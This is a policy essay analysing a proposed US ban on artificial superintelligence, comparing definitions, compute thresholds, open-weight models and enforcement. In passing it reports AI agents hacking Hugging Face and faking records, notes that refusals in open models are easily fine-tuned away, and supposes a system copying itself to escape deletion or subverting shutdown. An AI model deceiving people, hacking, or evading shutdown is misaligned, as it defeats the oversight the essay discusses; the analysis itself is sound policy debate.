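Those whose main worry is China might well accept a superintelligence controlled by the US government, since it would be a formidable defence. Others on the right would be uneasy about giving Washington any large new power. The American Conservative reports that conservative AI sceptics already disagree about whether the government should own shares in AI companies. A government that owned shares would profit from the companies' success, which would make it a poor judge of when to stop them.

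Sanders and Casar do not seem to see public ownership as the solution. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the new agency would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". Choosing destruction over public ownership fits a worry about control, because nationalising a dangerous system would not make it safer. Opposition to private wealth alone would not explain the choice, since a socialist could support nationalising a safe system.

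People who say that elected officials should decide may disagree about a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic restricted the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted no such limits and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In May, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, published an article asking whether public officials or private companies should make decisions about military technology. If officials should always decide, Anthropic was usurping the government's authority. But Pope Leo wants governments to move towards prohibiting autonomous weapons, so a Catholic signatory might be glad that Anthropic refused, even though it is an unelected company.

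Officials can also abuse the power to approve AI systems. The administration stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, and Trump has boasted of "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies while singling out Amodei. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants the government to be able to block dangerous systems, criticised the government for blocking an Anthropic model and said that officials must insulate these decisions from "impulse and political favoritism". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that critics feared the White House would misuse a licensing system. Humans First had asked for this president to have that power, and its members might feel differently about giving it to his successor.

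The deeper problem is that the sovereignty argument treats a people and its government as one thing. Governments have always needed many of their citizens to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign or leak, and workers can strike. A president with an obedient superintelligence would need far fewer of these people, and would have its help in winning the next election or staying in power without one. People who want citizens to rule therefore have good reason to oppose a government superintelligence, but those who want a strong nation may badly want one.

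Government control of superintelligence wouldn't protect the sovereignty of other countries. The Statement's signatories include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ireland would be no more self-governing under a superintelligence controlled by the US government than under one controlled by a Californian company. In his speech to the General Assembly, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, said that countries could "compete, cooperate or slow down", and that he preferred cooperation. For a small country that can't win the race, national self-rule is a reason to want international limits, whereas Trump draws the opposite conclusion from it. The Statement calls for "strong public buy-in" without specifying which public has to agree.

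### The power that would remain

A ban on superintelligence would stop the companies from gaining a great deal more power, but they would keep their money, lobbyists and data centres, and Kremer's residents would still be paying for the infrastructure. The ban might even help the leading companies, because stopping everyone near the present frontier would make it harder for a newcomer to overtake them.

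The Declaration covers the rest separately, under its theme on monopolies and concentrated power, which is broad enough to apply to governments as well as companies. Sanders and Bannon could both use that theme against the companies without deciding what they think about the state.

Measures against monopoly can also work against a ban. If a court split one leading AI company into three, each would have less influence in Washington, but three laboratories would then be competing to build the most capable system, and a single large company is easier to inspect. People who fear oligarchs would generally prefer three companies, while people who fear extinction might prefer one, at least until a ban passed.

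## What would be banned, and for how long

Once a ban passed, its description of what companies may not build would matter more than the number of AI companies. The Statement's signatories never had to agree on a detailed description. Sanders and Casar needed one because people could go to prison for breaking their Act, and they published three versions of the description in September 2026.

### How high the bar is

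The Statement's organisers set a high bar by requiring superintelligence to outperform *all* humans at most cognitive tasks. A system that drafted contracts better than all but the fifty best lawyers would fall short on that task, and to qualify it would also have to outperform everyone at most other tasks.

When the sponsors announced the bill on 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said it would ban systems that "surpass human intelligence". The summary that Sanders and Casar published with the announcement set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. The word "match" seems to be missing from the bill itself, which they unveiled three weeks later. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the definition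 as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press report *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (Fortune, 2026) likewise refers to AI that "exceeds" human ability. An AI insurance agent that is only as good as a competent claims clerk might have fallen under the summary, but its owner would have a much better defence under the bill.

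The bill's threshold is still lower than the Statement's if "human" performance means an ordinary person's. Most adults can't read a chest X-ray, draft a contract or translate Korean, so a system could outperform the average adult in most domains and still be worse than a specialist in each of them. If "human" means the best human, the two thresholds are nearly the same.

The word "most" is a problem in both definitions, because somebody has to list the tasks before anyone can count them. Software would do very well on a list full of arithmetic and memory tests, and worse on one full of long projects with vague goals. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls the proposal naive about benchmarking and warns that it would leave room for "authoritarians to play games with the rules". An official with a grudge against a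 company could choose the tasks that company's model does best, so that the model falls under the ban. The Statement is just as vague, but this matters less because nobody will be prosecuted under it.

The Act's other test, whether a system could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, doesn't depend on counting tasks. The September summary gave "undermining the U.S. government" as one way of doing this, a phrase loose enough that a program that flooded an election with convincing lies might qualify. But the test is clearly meant to cover systems that could be very dangerous without being good at everything, such as one that excelled at hacking and strategy but was bad at poetry. The Statement's definition would miss such a system.

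Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill to assess and monitor AI systems contains a third definition. According to a summary on the site Congress Docket, it combines superhuman cognitive performance with long-term autonomous operation. The Statement's signatories would want to stop a system that answered any question better than any human expert but did nothing until asked, while the senators' definition might not cover it. MIRI's argument is mainly about systems that pursue goals persistently, so including autonomy should make sense to a person who signed for MIRI's reasons, but not to one who signed because she didn't want machines to do all the thinking.

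### The pause

Like MIRI's draft agreement, the Act sets its limit by training compute, which a company can measure in advance. It would pause work on "advanced" AI, which, according to Stan, means systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. MIRI's cap is a tenth of that, 10²⁴. Congress Docket's summary puts the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill at 10²⁶, ten times the Act's. A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore break MIRI's rules and the Act's, but the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not treat the resulting model as advanced.

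Better training methods would weaken any of these limits over time. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose another definition, which Congress would have to approve. This process is slow, but it at least accounts for the need to change the number.

The pause would begin at once and end when a new federal department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Full staffing is an odd condition because government departments usually have vacancies. A president who disliked the Act might leave posts empty and unintentionally prolong the pause. Quickly appointing people who wanted to end the pause would serve his aims better.

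### Whether the Act already bans today's models

The Act's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" may matter more than its definition of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them, and internal company use would count as deployment.

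The list begins with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. It also includes the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds three more abilities: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the AI system's own functions.

The strongest models of late 2026 probably aren't superintelligent in the Statement's sense. Whether they meet the Act's definition depends on which humans they have to beat. On the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI's charter uses that term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This is close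 to the Act's standard of beating human performance in most domains, and a prosecutor could point to the similarity. But Brockman was launching a product, and he said only that Astra could qualify.

The precursor list is a much easier case. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. If the pace doubled and AI caused most of the increase, AI alone raised the pace by at least 50 per cent. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts as "greatly", but Reason points out that they might not need to, because the bill also covers systems that "automate" the research, and the sponsors said in their September press release that today's models can do that.

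There is evidence of the other traits too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were hacking, and some faked records, which is a kind of deception. For the weapons trait, the sponsors have pointed to AI-designed viruses. Since one trait is enough, the Act, as quoted by Reason, would almost certainly ban the best models already on sale.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, complains that the bill punishes systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. Someone who fears extinction would answer that a law against superintelligence has to work this way. If nobody can safely test a superintelligence after building it, the law has to stop developers earlier, and the obvious place to draw the line is the ability to automate AI research.

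But the sponsors have described the Act as a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. If today's best models have a forbidden trait, they fall under the permanent ban, and the department couldn't give them a charter even if it wrote excellent rules and ended the pause.

The sponsors' summary describes a possible solution, in which the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. This might work for some abilities. A developer could perhaps train a model to refuse to help with weapons, or leave the relevant material out of its training data. Removing the ability to speed up AI research would be harder, because that research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. A model that couldn't do those things would be a poor assistant for programmers and most scientists. The 1994 federal assault weapons ban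 had the opposite problem. It identified some guns by features such as folding stocks, so manufacturers removed those features and sold much the same guns.

### Four systems

The table applies both texts to four systems.

| System | The Statement | The Act | Whose reasons call for stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model | Allowed | Probably allowed, unless it counts as helping to design weapons | Almost nobody's |
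| Companion chatbot | Allowed | Allowed, unless "deceiving humans" covers it | Parents; some religious signatories |
| Office agent as good as a good professional | Allowed | Uncertain; banned if it can greatly speed up AI research | Unions and others worried about jobs |
| General agent better than any human | Banned | Banned | Everyone's, though some would accept a safe one |

The protein-design model is the sort of AI the campaign praises most, because it does one job and has no plans of its own. But a model that can design a protein to block a virus may also be able to design a toxin, and the Act's weapons trait has no obvious exception for medicine. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about "medical breakthroughs", so he presumably doesn't mean to ban this one. A court could also allow it by deciding that it gives too little help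 with weapons to count. Bengio, who worries about misuse, would have reason to control who may use such a model, but neither text contains a rule about that.

A companion chatbot that tells a 13-year-old it loves her, or that it is a real person, is deceiving a human, so the Act, read literally, would ban it. The literal reading would also ban almost every other chatbot, including homework helpers, because any of them can write a convincing falsehood. A judge would probably read the Act more narrowly, since the trait is supposed to be one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the narrower reading would not help the parents because a chatbot that flatters teenagers doesn't lead to superintelligence.

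The office agent writes reports, builds spreadsheets, answers customers and fixes code, all about as well as a good professional. The Statement doesn't cover it, because the best professionals do better. Whether the Act covers it depends again on whose performance it is compared with. The agent is better than an average adult at most of these jobs, but no better than a good accountant at accounting. Its coding might be a bigger problem for its maker, because thousands of copies doing AI research might greatly accelerate that research, even if each was only as good as a decent engineer.

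Unions have the strongest reason to object to the office agent, but they want to bargain over such systems. The Act might ban this one, though for a reason unrelated to unions. People who signed because they fear extinction would mostly leave the agent alone until it became useful for building its successor. Humans First would want the government to approve it before release, and would presumably be happy for a good one to be sold.

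Both texts ban any general agent that is better than any human, and every group in the coalition has a reason to want that. The groups would disagree about whether to lift the ban if somebody proved such an agent safe.

### Narrow tools for medicine and science

Many signatories objected to superintelligence but were enthusiastic about other AI. In comments that Hardin collected, the actor Stephen Fry said there was "simply no need" for superintelligence to get the most out of AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, like Moore, called it "completely unnecessary", and argued that controllable tools would deliver AI's benefits more reliably. Gordon-Levitt wants tools that cure diseases and strengthen national security. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, contrasted such tools with AI "designed to replace people".

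These comments suggest that the public would lose very little from a ban, because narrow AI could still do the medicine and the science. That is surely right in some cases, such as protein design. But much research consists of reading what others have found, deciding what to try next, writing code and noticing that a result looks wrong, and a tool that helped with all of this would no longer be narrow. Forbidding it might delay some cures, and the signatories would need to say that the delay was worth it. Bengio comes closest to admitting this when he says that advances in frontier AI could unlock solutions to major global challenges.

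Education, which Hardin lists among the uses for controllable tools, shows how hard it is to draw a line between narrow and general systems. A program that drills children in multiplication is plainly narrow. A tutor that can explain photosynthesis, discuss *Macbeth* and work out why a child is stuck on fractions needs much the same abilities as a general chatbot, and its maker may well have started with a general model and told it to stick to schoolwork. Whether the tutor counts as narrow depends on whether the law classifies it by its purpose or by the abilities of the underlying model. Classifying by purpose would let a company keep a very capable general model and sell it as many narrow products, while classifying by ability would require a regulator to stop the tutor if the underlying model was too capable.

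Developers can also cross the line by combining permitted programs. A company could connect narrow programs for reading contracts, writing letters and booking travel, and add a planner to decide which to use. The combined system might do most of an office's work.

In a passage that Marcus recommends to Sanders and Casar, Aguirre proposes letting developers continue with narrow tools and with any system well below "the current frontier" in software development, hacking and autonomy. Systems with more "combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" would need proof of safety first. A weak general chatbot would therefore be legal, as would a protein-design model far better than any chemist. This fits the extinction argument well, which is about the danger from a system that is clever, versatile and able to act alone, but it does not help a translator who loses work to a narrow program.

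Aguirre's wording doesn't make clear what "current" means. If the frontier means the best systems at the time, the limit rises whenever anyone, perhaps in another country, builds something better, and a model that was illegal one year might be legal two years later. A limit fixed on the day the law passed would stay the same, but it would probably come to seem absurdly low if other countries kept building more capable systems.

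### Permanent, or until further notice

Sanders has used both conditional and permanent bans. A draft of his March 2026 bill for a moratorium on new data centres quotes the Statement's call for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is scientific consensus and public buy-in (Sanders's Senate office, 2026). The Act he announced six months later would make the ban on superintelligence permanent.

The reasons he gave don't quite explain the change. He said he wanted to stop systems that "humanity cannot fully control", and asked whether people really wanted something smarter than themselves that could act independently of human control. Both are objections to a superintelligence that nobody can control, so they would support a ban that ended once somebody could control it. MIRI, which considers the danger far worse than Sanders has suggested, proposes such a ban. *An International Agreement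 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances until development could proceed without the risks, and the word "premature" in its title implies that there may be a right time.

A permanent ban better suits signatories who believe that making a superior mind is immoral in itself, that people need to work, or that nobody could ever control a superintelligence. Fry says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power we could neither understand nor control. That doesn't follow from the campaign's definition, which is only about performance, but if Fry is right, the Statement's first condition can never be met and the ban he signed is permanent.

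A permanent law lasts until Congress repeals it. Marcus criticizes the ban because only an act of Congress could undo it. For supporters this is an advantage, since no agency could quietly give permission under pressure from industry. But Congress could repeal the Act without consulting scientists, for example because China seemed to be getting ahead or because the companies had spent enough on elections. The Statement's conditions are meant to prevent such an early end, and the Act has no equivalent. However, Congress could also repeal a conditional ban before anyone met the conditions.

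Marcus accepts that a pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but he thinks a permanent, unilateral ban on research would leave the United States behind. His main argument is that companies have a reason to pay for safety research if they can eventually pass a demanding safety test, but not if the ban is permanent. This is a good argument if the test is hard to cheat. If it isn't, as MIRI believes, companies would spend some of that money learning how to pass the test without making their systems safe.

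Either kind of ban could hinder safety research. Dean Ball raised this problem about the Statement, and the Act makes it worse because it forbids developing or possessing a system with even one precursor trait. A university team studying why models deceive people, for example, would need a model capable of deception.

### Who would decide that the time had come

The Statement requires broad scientific consensus but doesn't specify which scientists must agree. A survey of AI researchers would be easy to run, but many of the people who know most about the most advanced systems work for the companies that want to sell them, and some own shares. A panel would lack first-hand knowledge without them, but would have trouble persuading the public if it included them. The intergovernmental panel that reviews the evidence on climate change might be an example to follow, though it reports on changes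 to the atmosphere and doesn't decide whether to permit them.

Because the Statement uses the word "will," scientists would also have to predict how companies would behave, and experts on alignment have no special knowledge of that.

Instead of consensus, Aguirre's passage requires developers to demonstrate safety "with high assurance" to a capable independent authority. This is much easier to put into law, because an authority can hold hearings, demand evidence and give a ruling that a company can appeal. But it also gives one body a great deal of power, and people who distrust Washington will ask who appoints it. The passage also leaves out public buy-in, the Statement's other condition. Aguirre may have been writing only about safety, but a law copied from the passage would remove the only protection the Statement gives to people who would object to a safe superintelligence.

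Buy-in is the harder condition to measure. One measure is the poll that the Future of Life Institute published with the Statement. Hardin reports that 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure would include people who wanted the race to go ahead under sensible regulation.

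A company that wanted the ban lifted could also word the question in its own favor. It could ask whether people supported a proven, safe AI that might cure their children's cancer, and announce strong public buy-in the same day. A law would therefore have to fix the question in advance, along with the share of the public that counts as strong and how long the support has to last. The United States has no national referendum that could settle it. The usual substitute is a vote in Congress, and if that counts, the Act's permanent ban has a public buy-in condition of a sort, but not a scientific one.

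### Why the Alliance for Secure AI held back

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI would not endorse the Act's ban, although his group seemed a likely supporter. He praised the sponsors for "pushing Congress to act" and supported confronting the risks "head-on", but thought a more measured approach was necessary "to get this right".

In the statement as Roll Call quotes it, he doesn't say what was unmeasured, but his other positions suggest an answer. The Humans First letter he signed asked for government approval, not a prohibition, and he wanted a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. Someone with those views could accept the department's approval process but reject a permanent American ban that began before China had agreed to anything. He may also have objected to the precursor list, which would take existing American products off the market. Marcus, who isn't a conservative,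 also objects to the ban's permanence and unilateral start, so the opposition isn't simply the right refusing to follow Sanders.

Casar has since been looking for a smaller measure. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. He thought it might win Republican votes. He said it would last "until we have better control on the situation", which is a vague condition. Asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the Act. According to Reason, the Act uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, so the skinny bill would presumably borrow the Act's wording about automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

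Such a bill would address the step MIRI fears most, and Steinhauser might find it measured enough. Unions and parents would gain very little, because a company could obey it and still sell the companion chatbot unchanged. The company could also sell the office agent, as long as the agent wasn't used for AI research.

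## Open weights

Casar's skinny bill would forbid companies to use AI to build better AI. A company could obey by restricting the models on its own servers, but it couldn't restrict a model whose weights it had already published, because other people would be running copies on their own machines.

### What publishing a model changes

When people use ChatGPT or Claude, the model runs on the company's computers, so the company can monitor their requests. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting on open models, says that Anthropic screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons and can close accounts. Somebody who downloads an open model gets a copy of its files, so the developer can't screen their requests or cut off their access. If the developer later learns the model is dangerous, it can take the files off its website but can't delete copies people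 have already downloaded.

Developers also train most models to refuse certain requests. That training mainly changes how a model responds, and much of the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. Anyone with the files can continue the training on examples in which the model complies, a process called fine-tuning that takes far less computing power than building the model did. Researchers have found it easy to make a safe open model obey harmful requests this way.

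More training can also make a published model more capable. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, uses the same base and differs mainly in having had much more late-stage training, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Maier adds that Moonshot deliberately reduced the new model's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights. On one hacking test, Kimi K3 scored 33 per cent and K3.1 Pro scored 90.5 per cent before the reduction, according to The Next Web's October report, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot did this training itself, but another company with enough chips and skill could have tried the same with the published K3 weights.

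A published model can be under a legal limit at release and over it a few months later, because others can modify it. Sanders and Casar's summary of the Act therefore covers systems that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the banned level. But some modifications are easy for a company with a data centre and impossible for a hobbyist. A limit on training compute raises a similar problem. Suppose one developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and publishes it, and a second company adds 4 × 10²⁴. Neither has reached the Act's threshold of 10²⁵, but the finished model has used 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the law would have to specify whose operations count.

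Anyone can download these models, but not everyone can run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill well over a hundred times the working memory of a typical laptop. Other open models are small enough to run on a personal device (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), but they are much weaker.

### How far behind open models are

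Most of the capable open models are Chinese. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, from the company Z.ai, along with Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by taking an open model's score on an index that combines many tests and finding when a closed model on public sale first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

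Raschka's figures don't clearly show that the gap between open and closed models is narrowing, though people often say it is. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. The gap also depends on the skill. It appears longer in hacking, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM 5.3 as the best open model. All these comparisons leave out the stronger models that companies keep to themselves.

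If the United States alone stopped its companies, published models might match the frozen American ones in about three months. It would probably take longer, because Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from and would have to make more of the advances themselves. A White House official accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Stan's *White House* reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagrees.

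### Loss of control and monopoly

The Declaration's 33 principles, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's supplement, and the sponsors' summary of the Act do not mention open weights. The coalition's shared texts therefore leave the question open, and the reasons people had for signing them support different policies.

Someone who signed the Declaration out of fear of losing control has an obvious reason to limit the publication of model weights. The Declaration says that powerful AI systems must have mechanisms that let "human operators" promptly shut them down. An open model could meet a literal reading of that requirement, since whoever runs a copy can switch it off. But nobody can switch off every copy if some operators refuse. MIRI argues that we may get only one chance with a system that can out-plan us, and publishing such a system would remove whatever chance its developer had of shutting it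 down.

Some people who want a halt don't think it requires limits on publishing weights now. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues for stopping frontier development but adds that this "does not require banning open weight models". It says current open models aren't intelligent enough to improve themselves and can't work alone for long enough, and that companies behind the frontier lack the computing power to make up for these limits. Its author discloses working for a company that serves open models. The argument is reasonable about today's models, but if open models keep trailing by a few months, it will stop holding soon after the first closed model that can improve itself goes on sale. A halt before then would postpone the problem, at least until someone outside the halt published a better model.

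People who worry about misuse have less time. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and attackers can work out the flaw from the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, while it was months behind the best closed models at hacking. Bengio, who also fears misuse, has more reason to worry about a model like this than MIRI does.

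People who fear monopoly have a reason to support open weights. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent power from becoming massively concentrated. A small business that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt, and it doesn't have to send the developer its customers' data. The Declaration opposes both AI monopolies that "imperil entrepreneurship" and undue influence by AI companies over their own rules. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a similar concern from David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, that more scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies.

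The case for open weights may persuade a populist who distrusts Anthropic, but many of its loudest defenders are also very large companies. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter in July urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, says that open weights distribute AI's benefits "broadly across our economy". Nvidia would also gain chip sales from people running the models. Most users of a model too big for a laptop have to rent computers from a cloud company, so publishing the model shifts some power from the company that trained it to the company that owns the data centre.

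Mustafa Suleyman, who works at Microsoft, signed the Declaration. His signature doesn't commit Microsoft, and the letter doesn't commit him. The two texts are compatible only if the ban on superintelligence doesn't cover publishing a model that other people could turn into a superintelligence.

### Chinese models in American hands

Nationalists can object both to Chinese open-weight models coming into the United States and to American ones going out. The objection to Chinese models is easier to find. Raleigh (2026), in *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse*, warns conservatives about dependence, censorship and Chinese leverage over the West. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the strategy of giving the weights away and selling products around them to the way Huawei sold telecoms equipment. The model can't be switched off from Beijing, but a company that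 has built its software around Kimi will want the next version too, and Moonshot may not release its weights.

Nationalists have less reason at the moment to worry about American weights reaching China. Ergo scored 323 on the index, below Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Chinese developers have little to gain from it. Nationalists would have serious reason to worry if an American company published the weights of a model as good as Claude Fable 5.2, and just as much reason if somebody stole them.

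One way to reduce dependence on Chinese models is to ban them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says a ban would protect American companies from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* also opposes a ban, comparing it to the tariffs that keep out Chinese electric cars and raise prices. Another way is for American companies to publish better models of their own, which Hedlin recommends making a national priority. That might suit a nationalist who cares mainly about China, but it would release more powerful models that no one could recall, so a nationalist who signed the Statement would find it hard to accept.

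The Chinese government may settle part of this argument. In October it proposed export controls that would cover deploying certain advanced models overseas, but not selling access to them from a company's own servers (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). It also seems to recognize that it can't take back a published model. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, sees a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights.

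### Someone to sue

Megan Garcia could sue over her son's death because there were companies to sue. If a boy instead used a companion app that an anonymous developer made from a modified open model, or ran the model on his own computer, his mother might not be able to find out who removed the safeguards. Even the companies behind the July letter concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse" (copy hosted by Microsoft, 2026).

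The Declaration says that both developers and deployers should be liable for inadequate safety controls, and that it should be possible to find out who is responsible when AI causes harm. A court could apply the first rule to the original developer. But if Meta were liable for whatever strangers did to its model, its lawyers would probably tell it to stop publishing, and the parents would have brought about a ban on open weights that they hadn't asked for. If only the deployer is liable, the mother can't recover anything under the Declaration's rule when the deployer is anonymous. Pope Leo's warning about people left to confront "a faceless entity" was about legal personhood for AI, but it also applies to her.

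Unions are in a better position, because they bargain with employers. If an insurer runs an open model on its own computers, its clerks can still strike. But open models usually cost less, which makes it cheaper to replace the clerks. Performers have more to lose, because SAG-AFTRA wants AI companies to pay for licences to use its members' performances, and it can't negotiate with thousands of strangers who have each downloaded a program that imitates voices.

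### Would a threshold satisfy everyone?

The usual compromise is to let developers publish weaker models freely and restrict only the stronger ones. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights. It wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and speaks well of industry proposals that would exempt weaker models built by startups and universities. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, agrees that capability matters more than openness, but thinks restricting access may favour large AI companies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers, with more openness for models that have been shown to be safe.

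Anthropic argues that testing, not prior assumption, should determine whether open models are riskier. This is right about what a model can do, but less convincing about what happens when the test is wrong. A company that discovers a flaw in a closed model can withdraw it the same day, but nobody can withdraw published weights, as Anthropic itself says. That difference is known before any test begins, and it is a good reason to demand a wider margin of safety from open models. Testers would also have to examine the model as an attacker might leave it, with the refusals trained away and extra training added, and decide how much money to assume the attacker has.

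It is even harder to decide where to set the threshold. GLM 5.3 could already attack Firefox, so a limit strict enough to keep that ability out of open models would have blocked one of the best open models in the world. A looser limit, set a fixed distance behind the best closed models, would rise as those models improved.

Moonshot kept material about cyberattacks out of K3.1 Pro's training before publishing it. Restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing a refusal, because somebody has to supply the material again. But the model scored 81 per cent on a hacking test, up from its predecessor's 33 per cent, so leaving the material out had prevented less than a fifth of the improvement.

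A bill that Josh Hawley supports would require developers to give their weights, code and training data to a federal evaluation programme (Reason, 2025). Officials could then examine a model without anyone publishing it. That would suit people who want the government to see what the companies have built, but it would not help a small business that wants its own copy.

The people in the coalition who fear extinction have the most to gain from a threshold, because they fear the strongest models. People who fear monopoly would gain less, since the public could have every model except those that give the companies their power. Parents would gain almost nothing, because the companion that keeps a 13-year-old up until three in the morning could be a weak model, which the threshold would still allow. A rule for app stores and the companies that run companion services would help the child more, whether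 or not the weights could legally be released.

Any threshold would also come too late for models that people have already downloaded. If the Act's precursor list covers the best closed models on sale, it probably covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as capable as a closed model from September. Because the Act bans possession too, an American university with a copy would then have to delete it. The new department could supervise that deletion, but it could not reach copies in Shenzhen or São Paulo.

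## Enforcement at home and with China

Even inside the United States, the new department would have to find a banned system before it could supervise its deletion. Under the Act, officials could monitor AI companies while they build systems, and people who evaded the rules would face prison.

### The department and its penalties

The department would have cabinet rank, and a board of AI experts would advise it. After the pause ended, a company with a charter would have to send the department a plan before training a large model. Officials would then monitor the system at what Sanders and Casar call "all stages of the lifecycle", looking for abilities such as subverting a shutdown command, and would supervise the company while it removed any they found. The public could use the system only after the department's final approval. Monitoring during development matters more than that approval,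 as the July break-in showed.

If the system turned out to be a superintelligence, the department would supervise its destruction. This would be harder to verify than the destruction of chemical weapons, where inspectors can count the shells. A model is a set of files, and officials who watch a company wipe its disks can't tell whether somebody kept a copy. They would depend on records of who had access and on employees willing to report a colleague. If MIRI is right, a system able to out-plan its makers might also have copied itself elsewhere before the officials arrived.

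In some cases, people who broke the ban or the pause, or tried to, could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The sponsors compare this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves a company or cancels its charter.

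Officials might hesitate to use a penalty that severe. Many thousands of employees lost their jobs when the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction in 2002, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Closing an AI company could also affect hundreds of millions of users. Its chips, staff and model files would outlast it, so the department would have to stop rivals from acquiring them.

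Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so anyone who trains a large one knows it might have a forbidden ability. A prosecutor could call training it reckless, and an engineer could face prison for what is now ordinary work.

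But a law that punished only intentional violations would miss the accidents that worry Russell and Bengio. As far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. One compromise would reserve prison for people who hide a system from the department or ignore an order to stop. Prosecutors could prove either offense more easily than they could prove what an engineer should have expected, and few libertarians would defend either one.

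The pause would begin at once, while the department meant to police AI companies was still hiring. Until it had staff, federal prosecutors would presumably have to find out who was training what without specialist help. Companies would have the most reason to finish a half-trained model during those months.

### Congress or the president

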